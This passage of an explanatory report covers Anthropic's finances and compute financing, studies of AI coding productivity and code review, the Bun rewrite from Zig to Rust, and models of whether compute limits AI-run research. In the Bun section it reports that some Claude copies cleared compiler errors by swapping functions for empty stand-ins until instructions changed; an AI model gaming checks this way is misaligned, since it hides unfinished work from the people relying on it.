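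Demand could fall quickly. About 80% of revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service. Amodei said in a podcast in early 2026 that if his forecast were off by a year, or if growth were 5x instead of 10x, "then you go bankrupt". But he was describing a company that buys enough compute for the faster growth. In December 2025 he had said that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

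If sales disappointed, Anthropic could first stop renting expensive compute at short notice. It could then end the SpaceXAI deal, which will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery. But it would still have to pay for chips under its contracts with minimums, even if customers no longer needed them. Its researchers could then use more of those chips, at least until the money ran out. Researchers and customers now compete for the same chips because demand exceeds supply.

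### Suppliers who also invest

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more if certain conditions are met. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and resell Claude through their cloud services. Sales of Claude through these services brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies keep a fee, so they were among the main beneficiaries when Anthropic's payments to partners rose by $2.7 billion.

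Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales, and both the investments and the purchases are on record. In Anthropic's case, the investments are too small to support the stronger allegation that suppliers are creating the demand for their own products. Even if Amazon and Google invest everything they have promised, their investments will equal 30% and 38%, respectively, of what Anthropic must pay them. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale, which is less than 3% of Anthropic's commitments. The rest has to come from other investors and, above all, customers.

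According to OpenAI's accounts, SoftBank and Microsoft, both large investors in the company, paid it $867 million and $303 million in 2025, together 9% of its revenue. The remaining 91% came from other customers, some of whom may themselves have depended on money from AI investors.

These arrangements concentrate risk, because a supplier that takes shares in a customer can lose both the investment and the sales if the customer fails.

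### Cloud companies' capital spending

If a cloud company spends $10 billion on chips that it expects to last five years, it pays the full amount at the start but records a cost of only $2 billion a year in its accounts. It can therefore report healthy profits while running short of cash.

All but one of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they have to draw on savings or raise money to cover the difference. Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion in the week of Anthropic's filing, according to Hindustan Times.

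For now, the cloud companies' shareholders and lenders pay for much of the hardware that AI developers rent. This lets developers grow with little capital of their own. Anthropic, for example, spent only $482 million on lasting assets in the first half of 2026. If developers keep paying rent for long enough, the cloud companies will recover their investment, and AI customers will ultimately have paid for the hardware.

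### Electricity users, memory buyers and universities

Data centres could raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. A new site may need power lines or substations, and if the network company spreads a $500 million upgrade over five million households, each pays $100. Demand can also grow faster than supply and push up the price for everybody. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users. IBTimes UK stresses that the orders are not evidence that Anthropic's contracts have raised anyone's bill.

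Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. It also said it would bring new power generation online or, where that isn't possible, estimate and cover the effect on prices. The promise could leave out much of its electricity use, because the company is still working out what to do about capacity it rents in existing data centres. Households in some regions may be subsidising AI, but showing this requires local data on upgrades and prices.

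The rise in memory prices is well documented, but it is less clear who ends up paying for it. The companies that design AI chips were the first to pay more, when the price of high-bandwidth memory jumped in early 2026. They can pass the increase on to cloud companies, which can pass it on to AI developers. Memory manufacturers also supply phone and laptop makers, and when they switch production to memory for AI chips, ordinary memory becomes scarcer. If memory accounts for 15% of the cost of a laptop's parts and its price doubles, the parts cost 15% more. But memory prices also rise and fall for other reasons, and the figures on AI chips don't show how much of any increase AI has caused.

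Universities and small firms pay the same chip rents as everyone else. After rents rose 30% in early 2026, a fixed research grant bought 23% less compute (1 − 1/1.3), which was a modest transfer to the owners of the chips. Academics lose more from being excluded from frontier research, but that isn't a transfer in the same sense, because no ordinary grant would have covered a $500 million training run at last year's rents either. They also gain something from the companies' spending, because they can download some capable models for free and the price of a given ability keeps falling. Nobody has measured the research that the excluded academics would have done, so whether the field loses good ideas without them is a matter of opinion.

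### Lenders and the risk of a funding reversal

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops compute from growing. Its evidence is a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders still provided or committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

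About $34.5 billion of this is for Google-designed chips. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the rent repays the debt. The lenders fall into three groups:

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom covers losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
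| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying while all the debt was outstanding and the chips sold for $14 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive that money and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $16 billion. The B lenders would lose everything. Broadcom gives this guarantee because it profits from selling the chips. The guarantee may save as much as $660 million a year in interest on the A2 debt (2.75% of $24 billion), which ultimately benefits Anthropic. This is an upper limit because the A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before the B lenders.

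Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Fluidstack will rent the buildings and sublet them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay.

These deals show that lenders will pay for AI hardware years before the revenue arrives. They are weaker evidence that lenders trust AI developers, because Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip debt. Those guarantees could fail when lenders most need them. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would be losing sales at the same time, and used AI chips would sell for very little. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same method to finance more than 20 gigawatts of AI hardware by 2028. The first deal cost about $34.5 billion for slightly over a gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts could require nearly $700 billion for chips alone. Broadcom announced a second deal, worth $63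 billion, on the day of Anthropic's filing.

Zitron doubts that the money will keep coming. He sees no way for OpenAI to become sustainable, given how fast its losses grew in 2025. According to thezvi, the AI critic Gary Marcus likewise sees no chance that Anthropic will meet its financial projections. Their best evidence is that Anthropic's growth has slowed while competitors are forcing prices down. Zitron's case has weakened since he made it, because Anthropic also earned less than it spent on compute in 2025 and then came close to breaking even within a year, though it is uncertain whether OpenAI will do the same.

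The record share sale is evidence against an immediate reversal, but it reflects investors' views in only one week in November. Investors can change their minds much faster than a developer can get out of a ten-year contract. Investors had worried about high valuations for weeks before the filing, and rating agencies place Anthropic's debt one notch below investment grade, the level many cautious lenders require.

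If new finance stopped, compute would keep arriving for a while. Lenders on the first chip deal release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment is delivered, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. A developer with savings could even gain by renting or buying chips cheaply from rivals that had run out of money.

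## AI systems that write and maintain code, since 2021

Money from investors and customers pays for engineers as well as chips, and much of the engineers' work is writing, checking and repairing software. In 2021 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, previewed Copilot, an AI assistant that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. Later tools could edit whole files on request, and coding agents now carry out a task and return a finished change. Such tools could lower the cost of maintaining software by doing some of the work, but they could also raise it by producing more code to maintain.

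### From a written change to a repaired one

Programmers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the project's main code. Automatic tests run on it, and a colleague reviews it by reading the code, commenting and eventually approving it. Merging adds the change to the main code, and a release delivers a batch of merged changes to users. If a change is faulty, somebody has to repair it or revert (remove) it.

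Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers have time for 120. If AI halves the writing time, the team writes 200 changes a week but its reviewers can still check only 120, so output rises by 20% and the queue grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks, 800 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven weeks (800/120).

The team can clear the queue by moving people from writing to reviewing. Its output then depends on the total labour that each change takes:

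hours per change = w + c + p × h,

where w is the time to write it, c the time to review it, p the share of merged changes that prove faulty, and h the time to repair one. With 4 hours of writing, 1 hour of review, 2% faults and 10 hours per repair, a change takes 5.2 hours. Halving the writing time reduces this to 3.2 hours, so the team can produce 1.6 times as much, not twice as much. Even if writing took no time, it could produce at most 4.3 times as much (5.2/1.2).

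Less careful review would raise output further. Halving the review time saves half an hour per change, which is worthwhile unless more than five extra faults per 100 changes get through, if each fault takes 10 hours to repair. But the repairs come later, so a manager who counts merged changes will notice the saving first.

### Trials and surveys of programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much AI helped them by about 40 percentage points.

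METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI seemed to speed developers up (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

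Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement, which the first trial had shown to be poor. In early 2026 METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Part of the difference may come from jobs that people took on only because AI had made them easy. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

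METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saved seven METR staff. An AI model read 5,305 records of their work with the agent and estimated how long each task would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, but METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true gain in productivity.

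### How much of the extra code reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub users through the stages of software production. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user in the same week a year earlier, since many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had the following effects:

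| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI tools produce at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity describes how easily one input can replace another, and at 0.25 the two mostly have to grow together. If code and review have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, and both start at 1, then

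output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

A count of releases may understate the gain, because a team that publishes monthly can put more into each version. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large app marketplaces, with no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Their data don't cover software that companies write for themselves, which includes most of the code behind frontier models.

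Automated testing can also delay changes. According to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, the testing company CircleCI found that its customers' test runs rose by 59%, while activity on the main code fell by 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of attempts to build the software succeeded, the lowest share in five years.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The paper covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

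The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase had causes other than AI. To isolate AI's effect, a study by He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached by April 2026. Only about 12% came at once, and the rest came as developers used the tools more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

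The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also worked only about one extra day a month. But the gain was much larger in projects that began in 2022 or later (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be due to chance). AI may have helped least with the old code that usually needs the most upkeep, though the newer projects also used more modern technology.

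Human review did not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests labelled as AI-written | Near 0% | About 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which implies that the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32%/11%). People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they did more review in total but examined a smaller share of the code. After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

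So far this has not led to a visible rise in faulty code at the company. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so developers undid a smaller share of changes. But bug fixes grew 2.6-fold. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones, and He and colleagues had no fault reports to show which. Revert counts also don't capture code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

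The tools were cheap compared with salaries. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. For an engineer who costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds about 6%. But spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in those nine months, and another increase of that size would make the tools a major expense.

### Code quality and the work of maintainers

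Research on the quality of AI-written code is divided. He and colleagues cite an earlier study by their lead author, which found a lasting trade-off between speed and quality in open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2026), which found no loss of maintainability when developers later extended code that others had written with AI. Such an experiment can show whether code is easy to extend soon after it is written, but not whether it still is after years of changes that few people have read.

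Many open-source projects depend on volunteer maintainers, who review outside contributions and decide which to accept. An AI coding agent can save a contributor hours of work without saving the maintainer any time. If a smaller share of contributions is usable, the maintainer has to read more of them for each one worth merging. On average, a maintainer reads 1.25 contributions for each usable one if 80% are usable, and 2 if half are.

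Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues note earlier reports that projects merge AI-written pull requests less often than human ones (*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, 2026). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human pull requests. Some of those comments may come from other AI tools. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in popular projects.

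That study also found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 requests from agents, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that projects choose what to skip according to risk. Among projects that merged some requests without review, agents' requests went unreviewed 69% of the time for tests and 25% of the time for bug fixes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of requests written jointly by people and AI came from contributors who did not own the code. These requests passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

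In several of these studies, agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones. But agents in open-source projects often get simple, well-defined tasks, and requests that skip review merge quickly. When He and colleagues compared requests of similar size by the same author, which removes much of this difference, they found a delay instead. Fast merging in open-source projects is therefore poor evidence that AI-written code is easier to check.

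Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), as reported by He and colleagues, found that the additional output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. A project could therefore lose the people who understand its code even as it receives more code than before.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many tools leave none. People reviewed about 80% of the other requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted the weight given to each contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Review rates for contributors whom the study calls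 "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% among projects active throughout. Frontier developers keep most of their important code private and may review it differently.

### The Bun rewrite

The fastest documented case of AI-assisted maintenance on a large program is the rewrite of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, so this is a first-hand account of his own team's work and his employer's model.

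Sumner wanted to stop having to fix the same kind of memory bug. Zig leaves programmers to release memory at the right moment, and mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before a program can run. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to translate it from Zig to Rust, during which they couldn't have fixed or added anything else, so the team would never have done it by hand.

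Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some copies dealt with these by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the instructions. He merged the new code after it passed, on every supported system, Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks.

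At Anthropic's list prices, the work before merging cost about $165,000. Having engineers do it would have cost $600,000, if an engineer costs $200,000 a year. The comparison leaves out Sumner's time and everything the team had to do after the merge. By July the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, mostly in code that looked alike in the two languages but behaved differently. It had also completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous tests with unusual inputs, which led to about 15 more fixes.

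The record since then is good but short. Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version of Bun, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic had been shipping it since June. Prisma, an outside company, found that the Rust version behaved better in service than the old one and was easier to contribute to. Prisma also warned that people still needed to audit the "unsafe" code, where Rust's usual memory protections don't fully apply. In July, about 4% of the code, or 27,000 lines, was unsafe. Bun has since published the Rust version as its regular release, 1.4, with over 2,900 fixes, but that count includes all fixes since version 1.3.0, some of them made before the rewrite.

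Bun was also an unusually suitable case because the old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could check the result without anyone reading a million lines. A team building something new has neither advantage. Bun's team may now have more code to maintain, even if each line causes fewer problems. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, though that count may include comments that the Zig count left out.

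### How much upkeep still slows AI developers

The largest program that a team can maintain is R = T/f, where T is the number of changes the team can make each year and f is the share of the code that needs attention each year. If AI tools raise T by 46% and f stays the same, the team can maintain a program 46% larger. If careless additions also raised f from 50% to 73%, the gain would disappear. The evidence that the tools raise T is fairly good, at least in newer code. The measurements of f cover too short a time to show whether AI-written code will need more upkeep.

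For AI developers, the saving in money is modest. If all their staff became 1.46 times as productive, the same work would need 32% less labour (1 − 1/1.46). Staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4, so at that share the total would fall by 9–15%. This overestimates the saving, because much of a researcher's work isn't coding. Saving time matters more than saving money to a company racing to release its next model. Much of such a company's code is also recent enough to be on the favourable side of the difference that He and colleagues found, and the company can abandon an experiment's code once it has the result.

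Maintaining code probably still delays AI developers, increasingly because people have to understand and check changes rather than write them. Developers can shorten the delay by letting AI review more of the code, but they then risk missing faults in the software that trains and tests their models. Nobody has measured how many weeks maintenance adds to the development of a frontier model. Faster coding will shorten that development time only if researchers also have the chips to run their experiments.

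## Whether computing power limits AI-run research, since 2025

AI researchers think of changes to a model, write the code to test them, run the tests and interpret the results. AI systems could take over all of this except running the tests, which requires chips however clever the researcher is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer's current compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers now employ.

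Some researchers think AI-run research could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion. AI systems would find better methods, the improved systems would do still better research, and they would make years of progress in months without any new chips. Others expect the extra AI researchers to spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

The previous section's formula for code and review is one case of a function that economists often use to describe how two inputs combine:

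Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Here Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and a is the weight of compute. The exponent r is related to s, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, by s = 1/(1 − r).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, a is 0.5, and AI then multiplies labour by 10 while compute stays the same. If s is 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. If s is 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3.

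| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | Unlimited |

If s is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however many AI researchers there are. If s is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough careful thought can make up for missing experiments. The stock of chips is still growing, so research could speed up even if s were close to 0, but only as fast as the stock grew.

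### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a developer that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per employee, and the increase is larger if compute replaces labour easily. From 27 yearly observations, they estimated s at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

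A developer that trains larger models may need larger experiments too, so they then re-estimated s, replacing compute with the number of experiments the developer could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

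An invented example shows how the same behaviour can support both results. Suppose wages double, the price of an operation halves, and the largest models need 20 times as many operations. Labour now costs four times as much relative to an operation. But a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before, so labour costs a fifth as much relative to an experiment. Suppose the developer then spends a larger share of its budget on compute. If compute is measured in operations, the developer has shifted spending towards the input that became relatively cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If it is measured in full-size experiments, the developer has shifted spending towards the input that became relatively more expensive, as buyers do with complements.

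| Data or method | s, counting operations | s, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could be on either side of 1. So the finding of strong substitutes depends on how one prices a chip.

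A more serious problem with the finding of strong complements is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every developer in every year, so the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with wages and training compute. Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Epoch AI's later figures suggest that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though Epoch AI and The Information may define research and training compute differently.

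The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu urge caution and don't say which of the two models is right.

### From a speed-up to an explosion

A single jump in output isn't an explosion, which requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Whitfill and Wu write the speed at which methods improve as

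speed = constant × A^φ × Y^λ,

where A is the quality of existing methods and Y is research output from the function above. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. When AI does the research, better methods also increase labour, because the same chips can run more copies. With chips fixed, the growth rate then rises without limit if

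- φ > 1, when s is below 1;
- φ + (1 − a)λ > 1, when s is exactly 1;
- φ + λ > 1, when s is above 1.

For example, if φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and a is 0.5, an explosion occurs when s is above 1 (0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2) but not when s is 1 (0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8) or less. If φ were above 1, even a fixed team of human researchers would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their model an explosion depends largely on s.

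### A model of AI labour without experiments

This way of counting labour implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

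An explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. At Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, AI that did half the tasks at unlimited speed would raise research output at most 5.9-fold (0.5^(−1/0.39)). If only capability rises, developers have to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The returns to research must therefore exceed 1 for both, meaning that doubling cumulative research more than doubles AI efficiency and also more than doubles the output that the remaining human tasks allow.

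Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing its yearly logarithmic growth by that of research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, and counts only the growth that came from better software. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The returns are 3.45, well above 1, though METR's tasks may not be typical of AI research.

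When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That share depends on the ranges, which Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency growth affected the results most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth range from about 1.1x to 3.2x a year.

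Tadepalli deliberately leaves out compute for experiments and for training, so the model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. As a rough calculation, if experiment compute makes up half of research input and has grown 3.3x a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, then research input has grown faster than staff numbers alone. This lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.9. If the stock of chips stopped growing and s were 1, only the labour half of research input could still grow, and the returns would fall to about 0.45. Including experiment compute therefore makes an explosion unlikely, rather than about as likely as not, unless labour can replace compute more easily than this calculation assumes.

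The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it never allows AI to do every task. Such judgement or full automation could make an explosion more likely. Chan and colleagues start from full automation and cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the returns between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns stayed at those levels and there were no other obstacles, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Limited compute for experiments is one possible obstacle, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed.

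### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers already save compute by training a series of small models and fitting a curve to the results to predict how a large model would perform. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were perfectly informative, researchers could run 1,000 of them with the compute for one full-size run. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

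They could also choose experiments better. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement and AI raises that to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. In the earlier example with s at 0.5, this is equivalent to doubling K, so ten times the labour raises output 3.3-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Chan and colleagues provide some evidence that AI can do this, reporting that AI systems are sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But the gain has a limit, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

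Methods that need less computing power would let developers run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Many such savings could add up, but some are limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most become twice as fast. More efficient training also doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments if developers use the savings to train more capable models, because the experiments then have to grow too.

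The main reply is that small experiments can miss what matters at full size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Gundlach and others, which found that methods had improved about 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x at small scale. By Tadepalli's account, the same study found a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of 2.6 of which came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A researcher who tested such a change on one small model might have seen almost no benefit. Tests at several small sizes could still show that the benefit grew with scale, but not how far that growth would continue.

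If progress depends on scale in this way, better methods might be of little use until developers had more chips for training. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that researchers found methods suited to large models because developers kept building larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work without extra compute, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

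Confirming a result at full size also takes time. Training runs can last three months or more, so a developer that had to finish one before starting the next could complete only about four a year, even with unlimited labour. Chan and colleagues note that developers could instead keep improving the same model after its main training, but that it is unclear how far this can go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that abundant AI labour will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Frontier AI research is computer science, but its need for full-size runs makes it partly like particle physics.

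### What developers report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that leads to AI designing its own successor if it continues far enough, "given enough compute". Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues have collected the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
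| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Baseline (2024) | About 8 times as many (second quarter of 2026) |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 50% (models released in 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models internally | Baseline (early 2026) | 100 times as high (July 2026) |

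These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated the 26% by dividing its model development into 378 categories of task and weighting each by the staff time it takes. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). This method also gives very little weight to a task that takes one employee an hour but occupies thousands of chips for a week.

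OpenAI's figure shows that AI labour uses chips, as experiments do. OpenAI published only the growth in AI labour's share of compute, not the share itself. If the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, AI labour has begun to compete with experiments for compute, but if it rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, the effect is negligible.

For now, people may limit AI-run research more than chips do. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. So if research has sped up less than coding, experiments aren't necessarily the reason.

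### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates of s inconclusive. They ask instead how much research effort increases when AI becomes one ECI point more capable. For AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better methods.

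They set the return to research at about 1, because methods have improved roughly 3x a year while staff and experiment compute have grown at about the same rate. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm) adds 6.5 ECI points. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

Their estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when trials had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The gain over those 16 points would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

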